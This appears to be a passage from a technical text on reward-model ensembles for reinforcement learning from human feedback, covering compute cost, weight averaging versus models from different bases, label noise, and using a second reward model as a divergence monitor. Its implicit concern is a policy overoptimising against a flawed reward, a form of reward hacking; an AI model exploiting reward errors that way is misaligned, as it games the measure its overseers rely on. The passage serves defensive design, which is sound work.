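The inference budget may allow more than one reward model. If the policy and the reward model are the same size, generating a response, scoring it and computing the KL penalty each take about as much compute as one forward pass over the response, and updating the policy takes about as much as three. Scoring is then roughly a sixth of the total, so a second reward model adds about 17% to training compute, and using ten instead of one adds 150%. This estimate ignores memory, which may be the tighter limit.

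A second base model is worth adding only if it produces a reward model of similar quality. With only one good base, a weight average is the natural choice, though a reward model from a weaker base may still be useful as a monitor. If a team has only one good reward model from each of several developers, it can average their scores without further training.

Random labelling mistakes are a reason to use more fine-tunes per base, because they increase run-specific error and because weight averaging may filter out some of what the members memorise. Mistakes that annotators share aren't a reason to prefer either design.

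A second base is more useful the harder the policy will optimise against the reward. One weight average is probably enough for choosing among a few dozen responses. A second base is a sensible precaution for long reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, particularly when the reward models are small. A team that doesn't know how far it will train can start with one weight average, monitor it with a reward model from another base, and add that model to the reward if the two models' scores begin to diverge.
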